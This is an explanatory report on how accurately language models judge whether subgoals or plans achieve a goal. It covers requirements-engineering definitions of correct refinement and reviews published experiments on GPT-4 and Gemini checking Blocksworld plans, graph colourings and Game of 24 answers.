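# How reliably language models judge whether subgoals jointly achieve a goal

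## What it means for subgoals to achieve a goal

Goal decomposition means replacing a goal with smaller goals that are easier to assign, carry out or check. Railway engineers decompose "carry passengers safely" into rules about signals and doors, and project managers decompose a product launch into a task list. Language-model agents are programs built around a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They decompose a goal by writing a list of subtasks, then work through it. Before anyone acts on such a list, a person or program has to decide whether finishing every item would achieve the original goal. Agents often leave that decision to a language model, sometimes the one that wrote the list. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

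Measuring how often judges are right requires a right answer to compare with. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, had a precise account of what makes an answer right well before language models existed.

### Goals and what they take for granted

Axel van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* describes a method called KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"). A goal in KAOS is prescriptive, meaning that it states how things should be, for instance that train doors shall stay closed while the train is moving. Achieving a goal usually takes several parts of the system, which include passengers, drivers and sensors as well as software. Domain properties are descriptive and hold whatever anyone prefers, such as the fact that a train is moving exactly when its physical speed is not zero. Van Lamsweerde's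 *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* explains that people can negotiate or weaken a goal when it conflicts with another, but can't do the same with a domain property.

Some of what a goal relies on is less certain than physics. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2003) separates invariants, which hold in every state (doors are either open or closed), from hypotheses, which engineers merely assume (the tracks are in good condition). Expectations are less certain still, because they are goals that fall to people or devices outside the software, such as passengers getting off when the doors open at their destination, and the software cannot enforce them. "Domain assumptions" is a convenient name for everything about the world that the step from subgoals to goal takes as true. Requirements engineers call a goal together with a proposed set of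 subgoals a refinement, or decomposition, and *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) uses "domain assumptions" for propositions that must hold for a refinement to work.

The train doors show how much can rest on one such assumption. No program has direct access to whether a train is moving. It gets a reading from a speed sensor. So the requirement on the software becomes "doors closed while the measured speed is not zero", and the argument back to the goal needs a second line: the train moves if and only if the measured speed is not zero. With that line the goal follows at once. Take it away, and a sensor stuck at zero allows a moving train with open doors, the subgoal true throughout and the goal false. (An assumption of this type, about turning wheels, failed when an airliner landed at Warsaw.)

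### Three conditions

In van Lamsweerde's definition, subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ correctly refine a goal G, given a body of domain properties Dom, when three conditions hold:

- {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G (completeness)
- {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false (consistency)
- {⋀ⱼ≠ᵢ Gⱼ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i from 1 to n (minimality)

The sign ⊨ ("entails") means that the right-hand side holds in every possible history of the system in which everything on the left holds. The crossed-out ⊭ means that the right-hand side fails in at least one such history. The large ⋀ joins all the subgoals except the i-th with "and".

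The first condition, completeness, requires that the subgoals and the domain assumptions together guarantee the goal. Sufficiency is a plainer name for it, since "completeness" has several other meanings in logic. Consistency requires that the subgoals and the domain assumptions can all be true together. Without this requirement, contradictory subgoals would satisfy the first condition for any goal, because a contradiction entails everything. For example, no history makes both "doors always open" and "doors always closed" true, so no history can satisfy both subgoals and violate the goal. Minimality requires that removing any one subgoal loses the guarantee.

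Van Lamsweerde observes that an incomplete refinement leads to missing requirements, and a non-minimal one to unnecessary requirements. If an agent acts on a decomposition, an unnecessary subtask wastes some effort, but a missing one can keep the agent from achieving the goal. A judge that rejects a decomposition because of an unnecessary step is right about minimality but wrong about sufficiency. Unless the experimenters made clear which condition they were asking about, readers can't tell whether the judge's verdict is an error.

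Specialists can confuse the conditions too. *Early Verification and Validation of Mission Critical Systems* (Ponsard, Massonet and colleagues, 2004) presents FAUST, a set of tools for checking goal models, and states the same three conditions. But its proposed test for minimality is to find a history in which the goal holds and at least one subgoal does not. Such a history shows only that the goal can be reached in other ways, which doesn't mean that every subgoal is needed. Suppose one subgoal repeats the goal and the other is irrelevant. It is easy to find a history in which the goal holds and the irrelevant subgoal does not, so the decomposition passes the test even though the irrelevant subgoal could be dropped without loss.

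Whether all three conditions hold depends on what someone has written down. A good decomposition can fail the first condition if Dom omits a fact about the world, and a bad one can pass it if Dom includes a falsehood. The definition also doesn't cover whether G, as stated, is what people wanted.

### The train that rolls back

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a railway whose track consists of blocks, with signals that control entry to them. The goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next. Someone proposes two subgoals:

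- Progress when the signal is go: if a train is on a block and the signal ahead shows go, the train eventually reaches the next block.
- Signal set to go: if a train is on a block, the signal ahead eventually shows go.

These two subgoals do not guarantee the goal, though the gap is easy to miss, because neither keeps the train on its block until the signal changes. The second subgoal requires only that the signal change at some point, and the first applies only if the train is still on its block when that happens. When van Lamsweerde ran the pair through FAUST, the program produced a history in which the train goes back to the previous block.

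With numbered blocks, a history of this kind can be as short as three moments that repeat forever:

| Moment | Train is on | Signal into block 2 | Signal into block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | block 2 | stop | stop |
| 2 | block 1 | stop | go |
| 3 | block 1 | go | stop |

Both subgoals hold throughout. The train never faces a go signal on block 2, so the first subgoal does not apply there. On block 1 it gets a go signal at moment 3 and moves to block 2. The second subgoal holds because each signal turns to go after the train has arrived in front of it, although the signal into block 3 does so only while the train is away. The train therefore shuttles between blocks 1 and 2 and never reaches block 3, so the goal is false even though every subgoal is true. This history is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the subgoals are not sufficient. In symbols, a counterexample is a history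 that satisfies G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G, and engineers have several methods for finding one or proving that none exists.

The table also points to the repair. What goes wrong happens between moments 1 and 2, when the train leaves its block backwards, and the missing subgoal is that the train waits on its current block until it moves to the next one. Write C for "the train is on this block", D for "the signal ahead shows go" and T for "the train is on the next block". Let ◇ mean "eventually", let W mean "unless", and read ⇒ as an implication that holds at every moment. The goal is then C ⇒ ◇T, and the repaired decomposition has three subgoals:

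- C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T (progress when the signal is go)
- C ⇒ ◇D (signal set to go)
- C ⇒ C W T (the train stays put unless it reaches the next block)

Van Lamsweerde derives the goal from these subgoals in eleven lines. By the third subgoal, a train on a block either reaches the next block at some point or stays where it is forever. In the first case, the goal holds. In the second, by the second subgoal, the signal ahead eventually shows go while the train is still on its block. By the first subgoal, the train then reaches the next block.

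The three subgoals also meet the other two conditions. They are consistent because all three are true in an ordinary run, where the train waits, gets its signal and moves on. They are minimal because the train can sit at a green signal forever without the first, sit at a red one forever without the second, and shuttle back and forth without the third.

Someone who accepted the original pair might object that trains do not roll backwards on their own. This is a reasonable assumption, and if it is true of this railway, it belongs in Dom, where it replaces the missing subgoal and makes the original two sufficient. Otherwise, some driver, brake or program has to make it true. A judge that accepts the pair may therefore have made a logical error or relied on an unstated assumption, and a "yes" alone is not enough to tell which.

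### Sensible subgoals that collide

The train example is a case of omission, but subgoals can also conflict. Van Lamsweerde gives two reasonable-sounding subgoals, that train doors stay closed between stations and that they open when there is an alarm. These conflict when someone raises an alarm between stations.

van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, work through a more serious case, the emergency safety-injection system of a nuclear power plant. One goal is that the injection signal is on when, and only when, the water pressure is below a set point. Another is that the plant sends no injection signal during normal start-up or cool-down. On an ordinary day both hold, so the pair passes the consistency condition, which asks for only one history in which everything is true. During a start-up with low water pressure the first goal demands the signal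 and the second forbids it. Requirements engineers call such a circumstance a boundary condition. The sufficiency argument survives on paper, because it covers only the histories in which every subgoal holds, and in a low-pressure start-up there are none.

The repair is to write the exception into the first goal, but the control software cannot detect that the plant is starting up. One solution gives a human operator two buttons, one to block the injection system and one to reset it. The decomposition then relies on the operator pressing the right button at the right time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list ways this can go wrong, such as the operator forgetting to reset the system.

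Timing produces a third kind of failure. Ponsard and colleagues expect that most analysts would try to keep a moving train's doors closed by putting a guard on each of two operations: the train may start only if the doors are closed, and the doors may open only if the train is standing still. FAUST returns a counterexample that begins with the train stationary and its doors closed. Both guards are satisfied, both operations happen at the same instant, and in the second state the train is moving with its doors open. The guards are rules about actions and not subgoals in the strict sense, but the mistake is of the same kind, because each guard looks right alone and the fault appears only when the two are considered together.

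### Plan validity, contribution and sufficiency

Experiments on language models often run together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether a plan of concrete actions is valid. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. In van Lamsweerde's railway, the doors can be opened only if they are closed, the measured speed is zero and the train is at a platform. A plan that starts the train and then opens the doors fails at its second action. Plan validation starts from a known state, applies the effects of each action in order, and checks that each action's preconditions hold when it runs and that the final state satisfies the goal.

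Requiring each subgoal to contribute to a goal is much weaker than requiring the set to achieve it. Both of the original railway subgoals contribute to train progress, so a judge that asks whether each one helps will correctly answer yes twice, even though the two together do not suffice. The requirements literature uses both notions. Van Lamsweerde counts a goal as refined when the subgoals contribute to achieving it, and reserves the term "complete refinement" for subgoals that suffice given known domain properties. Nguyen and colleagues model a meeting scheduler in which one refinement has five subgoals, including collecting timetables and finding a suitable room. Finding a room helps to schedule a meeting but does not schedule it by itself. Separately from refinements, they draw "contribution edges" between pairs of elements. These are stronger than the everyday word suggests, because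 satisfying the first element forces the second to be satisfied. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check what "contributes" means in each.

Finally, sufficiency concerns the whole set of subgoals, and it differs from plan validity in two ways. A plan with a known starting state and fully specified actions produces one history that a checker can follow, whereas a set of subgoals permits many histories, and the goal has to hold in all of them. Formal planning languages also assume that nothing changes unless an action changes it, so a train stays on its block by default. In KAOS, van Lamsweerde notes, every change is possible unless some statement forbids it, which is why the train could roll away. A model's success at validating plans therefore does not show that it can detect a missing subgoal.

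Most of the best-known experiments measure plan validity. Examples include having GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, check its own plans, asking a model to go through a plan one action at a time, and comparing GPT-5's verdict with that of a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. In studies of written arguments, ratings of a premise's relevance measure contribution, and ratings of whether the premises are sufficient as a set measure sufficiency. Work on software goal models and agents' subtask lists comes closest to decomposition as defined here. Scoring each link between a subgoal and its parent measures contribution, but measuring sufficiency requires a score for the whole list. Grading a mathematical proof is the strictest test of sufficiency, since the axioms and the stated steps must logically imply the theorem.

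### What a reader would infer and what must follow

Language technology researchers study a version of this question but apply a laxer standard. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes tests of textual entailment, in which a program reads two passages and decides whether the second can likely be inferred from the first. In linguistics and logic, A entails B only if B is true in every case in which A is true. But the guidelines for an early textual entailment dataset required annotators to mark an inference as true when it was "very probable (but not completely certain)".

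One of the survey's examples shows how the two differ. The first sentence reports that Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the second that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. The dataset labels the second sentence as entailed, and any sensible reader would agree, but it does not follow logically because the team could have interviewed a thousand people twice. Under the textual standard too, a statement can be true without being entailed. Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion, but this is not entailed by the statement that he is a former professional tennis player.

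Critics objected early on that "entailment" was the wrong word for this, and Poliak would have preferred "inference" if the field were starting over. For judges, the choice of standard matters more than the name. The two original railway subgoals arguably entail that the train progresses under the textual standard, since a careful reader supplies the fact that trains wait at red signals, but they do not under the logical standard. A judge asked in ordinary English whether some subgoals "achieve" a goal isn't told which standard to apply. An experimenter who grades by the logical standard may therefore record as an error an answer that an annotator using the textual standard would have marked correct.

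The generous standard is partly justified because it allows background knowledge, without which almost nothing people write would follow from anything else. A formal treatment needs that knowledge too, and has to state it explicitly in Dom. But the generous standard also accepts subgoals that could fail to achieve the goal in improbable cases, and safety requirements exist largely to cover such cases.

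Good scores on textual-entailment tests also call for caution. In SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair on request, and their habits left patterns in the wording. Poliak reports that a program shown only the second sentence, and so unable to judge whether it followed from the first, scored twice as high on SNLI as one that always gave the most common answer.

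### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can accept a flawed item, which is a false acceptance, or reject a sound one, which is a false rejection. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives, but the names swap in papers that treat finding a flaw as the positive result. Precision is the share of accepted items that are sound, and recall is the share of sound items that the judge accepts.

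Suppose a judge reads 100 decompositions, of which 10 are sound and 90 have a gap. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Flawed | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The judge is right on 87 of 100 decompositions. It accepts 6 of the 10 valid ones, a recall of 60%. Only 6 of the 15 it accepts are valid, a precision of 40%, so an agent that acted on every accepted decomposition would act on a flawed one more often than not. When most items are flawed, accuracy mainly rewards rejection. A program that rejects everything without reading it scores 90% on the same set, higher than the judge, even though it never accepts a valid decomposition.

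Precision and accuracy depend on the mix of items as much as on the judge. If the same judge, which accepts 60% of sound decompositions and 10% of flawed ones, is given 50 of each, it accepts 30 sound and 5 flawed. Precision rises to 86% and accuracy falls to 75%. The rate of false acceptance among flawed items is still 10% in both sets, and the rate of false rejection among sound items is still 40%. Those two rates are the ones to look for in a published result, together with the share of flawed items the judge will see in actual use, which is often much harder to find.

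## GPT-4 checking its own plans, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 many researchers believed that a language model could improve its answers by criticising them and trying again, even on problems it usually got wrong at first. The belief drew on an old idea from computer science, that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested this belief on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. They used GPT-4 as the judge, so the error rates are historical, and later models benefit more from self-critique. The experiments are still useful because they give full counts of both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. They also show how easily the design of an experiment can make a judge look far too lenient or far too strict.

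### The loop and the puzzles

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used GPT-4 as both generator and judge. The generator read a planning problem and wrote a plan. The judge read the problem and the plan, then either declared the plan valid or explained what was wrong. After a rejection, the generator received the explanation and wrote a new plan. The loop ended when the judge accepted a plan or after 15 rounds, and the last plan counted as the answer.

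The problems came from Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs. Coloured blocks stand on a table, some in stacks, and a hand can move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, taking it off another block, and placing it on another block. Each problem gives a starting arrangement and a goal, such as having the red block on the orange one.

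The experimenters used VAL, a plan validator (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), to find out which plans worked. VAL was first built for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It reads the problem in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions, starting states and goals.

Researchers usually call VAL a sound verifier, but Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found bugs that make it accept some flawed plans. Their paper, *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, presents a replacement with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The bugs are unlikely to matter in a domain as simple as Blocksworld. Howey and colleagues make the more general point that any proof of soundness depends on how the meaning of the planning language is formulated.

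A larger study followed from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, who had circulated a first version in 2024. They kept Blocksworld and added three tasks:

- Blocksworld with misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", a block with nothing on top of it becomes a "province", and a block that stands on another "craves" it. The rules are otherwise identical.
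- Graph colouring. The solver gives each point in a small network one of a few colours, so that no two linked points share a colour. To check an answer, a program looks at each link once.
- Game of 24. The solver combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. To check an answer, a program works out the expression.

### Thirty-eight bad plans with the judge's approval

VAL found that 55 of the 100 final plans in the 2023 loop were valid. The judge had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%, and had rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 54 were valid, so its precision was 59%, hardly better than the 55% it would have had by accepting every plan.

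Stechly and colleagues print one such loop in full. At the start, the orange block is on the yellow one, the yellow one is on the red one, and the red and blue blocks are on the table. The goal requires red on orange, blue on red, and yellow on blue.

GPT-4's first plan fails at the ninth action, which picks up the red block while the blue one is on top of it. The judge rejected the plan for a different reason, wrongly claiming that the blue block was on top of the yellow one at an earlier step. The second plan tries to place the orange block on the red one, which already has the blue block on it, and the judge identified this fault correctly. The third plan puts the orange block on the blue one, and the judge accepted it.

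The third plan fixes the fault that the judge had pointed out, and every action in it is possible. But the tower it builds has red at the bottom, then blue, then orange, then yellow. The goal requires blue on red, red on orange and yellow on blue, and the tower meets only the first of these conditions.

### The same judge on a prepared mix

Stechly and colleagues also tested the judge outside the loop, on prepared answers. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, they used five plans: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that runs but doesn't reach the goal, a random one, and one GPT-4 had written. They did the same for the version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

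The 500 colourings were a similar mix. Some were correct, some had a deliberate clash, some had no clashes but too many colours, some were random, and some were GPT-4's own. The Game of 24 set had 1,000 correct expressions, 1,000 with a wrong operation, 1,000 with a wrong number, 1,000 random ones and 100 that GPT-4 had written.

| Task | Flawed items accepted | Sound items rejected | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
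|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.55%) | 24 of 155 (15.48%) | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.09%) | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 87.0% | 74.9% |

When the problems used misleading names, GPT-4 got only one more verdict right out of 500 than a program that rejects everything. In graph colouring it did worse than the program. It accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the flawed ones, so its approval was, if anything, a slight sign that a colouring was flawed. GPT-4 could hardly tell good answers from bad in these tests, despite an accuracy of 72% or 80%.

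The figures in the Blocksworld row are inconsistent. With 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections, 412 of 500 verdicts would be correct (82.4%), but the paper reports 359 (71.8%). In the appendix, which breaks the results down by kind of plan, the false rejections also total 24, but the false acceptances total 49, or 14.2% of the flawed plans. The judge therefore accepted somewhere between one in seven and one in five flawed plans.

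The tasks in the first two rows have the same rules under different names, so a judge that worked through the rules would make about the same errors in both. GPT-4's verdicts instead depended heavily on the names. It rejected 15% of sound plans in the first task and 97% in the second. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report a similar drop in performance when GPT-4 writes plans, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They take it as a sign that the model retrieves something like plans it has seen instead of working them out. The new names might also cause errors themselves, since "attack" and "harmony" have everyday meanings that interfere.

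### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On ordinary Blocksworld, the 2023 loop has a false acceptance rate of 84% and a false rejection rate of 2%. The second paper's prepared mix gives rates of about 19% and 15%, and the judge rejected almost everything on two of the other tasks. Accepting bad plans is the main concern in the first paper's results, but rejecting good ones is at least as great a concern in the second's.

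Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose which plans to count. The loop stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had accepted. When the judge rejected a plan, rightly or wrongly, that plan went back for revision and was left out of the count unless it was the last one before time ran out.

The published error rates include only the 8 rejections that still stood at the end of the loop, but the judge must have made about 256. Valmeekam and colleagues report an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, which makes about 348 plans over 100 problems, and the judge accepted 92 of them. If the roughly 248 uncounted rejections were all correct, the judge accepted 38 of about 293 flawed plans, or 13%. If some were mistaken, there were fewer flawed plans and the rate was higher. The share of flawed plans the judge accepted could therefore be much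 lower across all its verdicts than the published 84%.

Repetition alone can produce a gap of this size, because a judge that rejects about four in five flawed plans still has many chances to accept one. Suppose the generator never finds a valid plan for some problem, and the judge has an 18.55% chance of accepting each flawed one. The chance that it rejects 15 in a row is 0.8145¹⁵, or just under 5%, so about 95% of such problems would end with the judge approving a flawed plan. This is only an illustration, because it treats the verdicts as independent, which they surely were not, since each plan was a revision of the one before.

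GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the type of flaw. In the appendix's breakdown, it rejected all 100 random plans and 98 of the 100 that ran but missed the goal, but only 70 of the 100 with an impossible action. Of the plans GPT-4 had written itself, it accepted 17 of the 45 flawed ones (38%) and rejected 2 of the 55 sound ones. A judge in a loop checks plausible-looking plans written by a language model, never random ones, so 38% is a better guide to its performance there than the average over the whole mix of plans.

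The 2023 loop also had 55 sound and 45 flawed plans. These may be the same plans, although Stechly and colleagues say only that they sampled them from GPT-4's output. If so, false acceptances for the same plans fell from 38 to 17 when the experimenters changed the prompt. In 2023 the judge had no required answer format, whereas the experimenters later asked it for the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or for the unmet goal conditions. Prompts certainly had some effect. When the experimenters had GPT-4 give its reasons before its verdict instead of after, false rejections in Blocksworld fell from 15.5% to 8.4%, while false acceptances rose from 18.6% to 22.1%.

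### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

GPT-4 often rejected flawed plans without correctly explaining the flaw. Stechly and colleagues compared its explanations with VAL's. Among the 100 plans with an impossible action, GPT-4 rejected 70 but correctly identified the action and its unmet preconditions in only 8.

The closest thing in these experiments to an insufficient set of subgoals is a plan whose steps can all be carried out but don't achieve the goal. GPT-4 rejected 98 of the 100 plans of this kind, but it recognised that the goal was unmet in only 12 cases. In the rest, it had usually objected to an action that was possible.

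Similar errors occurred in the other tasks. In one problem with misleading names, the judge rejected a plan because it claimed the starting state did not include the fact "province b", which the problem states outright. The plan does fail, but two actions later and for another reason. In graph colouring, GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour and falsely claimed that they were linked. It did so for 72 of the 100 correct colourings.

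Game of 24 is the clearest case because the prompt asked for the expression's value as well as a verdict. GPT-4 computed the right value for 48.8% of the random expressions but gave the right verdict on 95.5%. Nearly any wrong value also differs from 24, so GPT-4 could miscalculate an expression and still correctly reject it. Less often, it correctly computed an expression's value as 24 and rejected it anyway.

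### What the judge did to the number of problems solved

Each figure below is the percentage of 100 problems solved. The column for the loop with a sound verifier gives the best result among the kinds of feedback Stechly and colleagues tried. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received no feedback. The experimenters sent it the same prompt repeatedly, and a sound verifier picked out any correct answer.

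| Task | One try | Loop, GPT-4 as judge | Loop, sound verifier | 15 tries, sound verifier | 25 tries, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |

In three of the four tasks, GPT-4 solved fewer problems when it criticised its own answers than when it answered once. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier paper on graph colouring alone, shows how this happened. The generator produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 problems, but the judge accepted none of them. In 39 cases the judge reported clashes that did not exist, and the generator replaced the colouring with a worse one. The fortieth counted as solved only because it was the last answer before time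 ran out. The judge accepted only four answers, and all four were wrong.

False criticism did further damage because the generator acted on it. In the same paper, when the experimenters deliberately told GPT-4 that a correctly coloured link was wrong, it changed the colours in 94% of cases, the same rate as when they pointed out a real clash. The generator therefore depended on the judge to report only real errors.

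Blocksworld is the exception, where the score rose from 40% to 55%. The judge accepted most sound plans, so it usually kept a good first attempt, and its correct rejections let the generator try again. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may explain some of the gain, regardless of what the criticism contained. They found the same ordering in the earlier experiment, where the loop solved 88% with VAL in place of the judge. With only 100 problems, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but the gap to 87% or 88% is far too large to be chance.

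Little of the loop's gain came from criticism. Fifteen independent tries with a sound verifier solved slightly more graph-colouring problems than the best loop. They nearly matched the loop on problems with misleading names, and in Game of 24 they kept about 70% of its gain over a single try. The extra tries didn't help without a way to recognise a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved about as many problems as it did with one try.

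The paper concludes that the amount of feedback makes very little difference, which fits three of the tasks but not Blocksworld. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 reached 60% when the verifier only marked plans as wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first error. Fifteen independent attempts reached 68%. Accurate criticism therefore helped more than extra attempts alone in the one ordinary planning task. But that criticism came from VAL, and GPT-4 could rarely supply it when acting as the judge.

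An appendix reports that telling the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict cut false acceptances in Game of 24 from 10.4% to 0.2% and false rejections from 20.7% to 4.3%. The loop then solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, compared with 38% with a sound verifier, but the judge needed 17 times as much output. The same instruction hardly helped elsewhere. In graph colouring, the judge still rejected 60% of correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than before, and the loop solved nothing. In Blocksworld, the loop solved 53% of the problems, about the same as before.

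### A model that guesses and a program that decides

Based on these results, Kambhampati and colleagues propose using a language model to generate plans and something else to judge them, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. A set of critics examines each plan. Some of the critics check hard requirements, such as whether every action is possible or whether the plan stays within budget. If the plan fails any of these checks, the model receives feedback and tries again. A plan leaves the loop only after it passes every hard check.

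Language models still have several roles in this scheme. They can judge style and preference, which have no exact standard. They can rewrite a plan in the format a critic needs and help a user fill in an incomplete request. They can also draft the domain description, which a human expert then corrects. But the guarantee comes only from the hard critics. If the model never proposes a workable plan, the loop returns nothing, which is better than approving a bad plan.

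Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, with VAL as critic, solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but about 10% when the names were misleading. They also tested the method on travel-planning requests in ordinary language, with critics that checked things like the user's budget. The best earlier prompting method had solved 0.7% of these requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Adding critics raised performance about sixfold, but most requests remained unsolved.

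The travel example also requires human judgement. Blocksworld has a complete list of rules for VAL to check, but for a holiday someone has to decide which requirements need a critic and what each critic should test. Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model suggest the list, under light human supervision. A plan that passes every critic is correct relative to that list, just as van Lamsweerde's subgoals are sufficient relative to the domain assumptions.

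### How far results on puzzles carry

Puzzles are useful for measuring judges because the right answer is never in dispute and experimenters can generate as many new problems as they like, which makes it less likely that the model saw them in training. A looser standard can't explain the judge's results on the 38 bad plans, since the prompt gave it all the rules and the goal conditions. Stechly and colleagues also argue that the skills involved are fundamental, because any other reasoning task must either draw on them or test memory.

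The argument is reasonable as a warning. If a model cannot judge whether a ten-step plan leaves the red block on the orange one, its approval of a longer and vaguer plan is weak evidence on its own. The argument is less useful for predicting error rates. GPT-4's false rejection rate ranged from 15% to 97% across four small puzzles, two of which were the same puzzle under different names. No one could have predicted one of these rates from another, so there is little reason to expect any of them to hold for a software project or a safety case.

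The puzzles also leave out what makes goal decomposition hard. All the domain assumptions are in the prompt, so these experiments don't test whether a judge would notice an unstated one. A model could, in principle, track blocks poorly but still spot a missing item in a familiar kind of task list, because it has thousands of similar lists to draw on.

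## Checking a plan one action at a time

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results for self-criticism in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had the same language model write plans and judge them, as GPT-4 had done in the Arizona experiments. On ordinary Blocksworld, their loop solved almost as many problems as it did with VAL as the judge. Their models were newer, but they also gave the judge different instructions. It had to go through the plan one action at a time and write down what each action changed.

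### The procedure on three blocks

The judge checks a plan the way the program VAL does, but writes out the steps. It receives the problem, the plan and a domain definition, which lists every possible action with its preconditions and effects. For each action, it looks up the preconditions, checks them against the current state and writes out the next state. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal. It must end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.

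Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a collection of test questions about planning, state the underlying rule in set notation. A state s is a set of facts. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). The action is possible when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

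Suppose a red block is on a blue one, the blue and green blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the blue block on the green one, and someone proposes a plan of four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take red off blue | red is on blue, red is clear, hand is empty | yes | hand holds red; blue and green are on the table and clear |
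| 2. Place red on green | hand holds red, green is clear | yes | red is on green; red and blue are clear; hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up blue | blue is on the table, blue is clear, hand is empty | yes | hand holds blue; red is on green and clear |
| 4. Place blue on green | hand holds blue, green is clear | no | |

Action 4 is impossible because red is on green, so the plan is wrong. Green was clear at the start, so a judge that checked action 4 against the starting description would wrongly accept it. If action 4 placed blue on red instead, every action would be possible, and the judge would find the error only by comparing the final state with the goal. Putting red on the table at action 2 fixes the plan.

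### What the loop solved

Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt usually included 16 solved problems. After a rejection, the model received its failed plan and the criticism and tried again, up to ten times. VAL scored the last plan but gave the model no feedback. In separate runs, VAL judged the plans instead, which shows how well the loop could do with perfect checking. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

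| Problems | First plan | Loop, model as judge | Loop, VAL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 (89.3 with voting) | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 22.3 | 35.2 (37.8 with voting) | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

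Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and the hard version has up to eight packages in four cities. In Mini-Grid, a robot has to move through rooms and find keys.

The last column separates judging failures from planning failures. On hard Logistics, the loop solved only a third of the problems. Replacing the judge with VAL would have raised that by six points, so in most of the failures the model couldn't write a good plan. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, the same replacement would have added 13 points.

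Other models benefited too, though unevenly. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

### How often the judge was wrong

Bohnet and colleagues plot the judge's errors but don't give the rates as numbers. They describe false acceptances as the most frequent error and false rejections as very rare. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on graph colouring, where it rejected nearly every correct answer.

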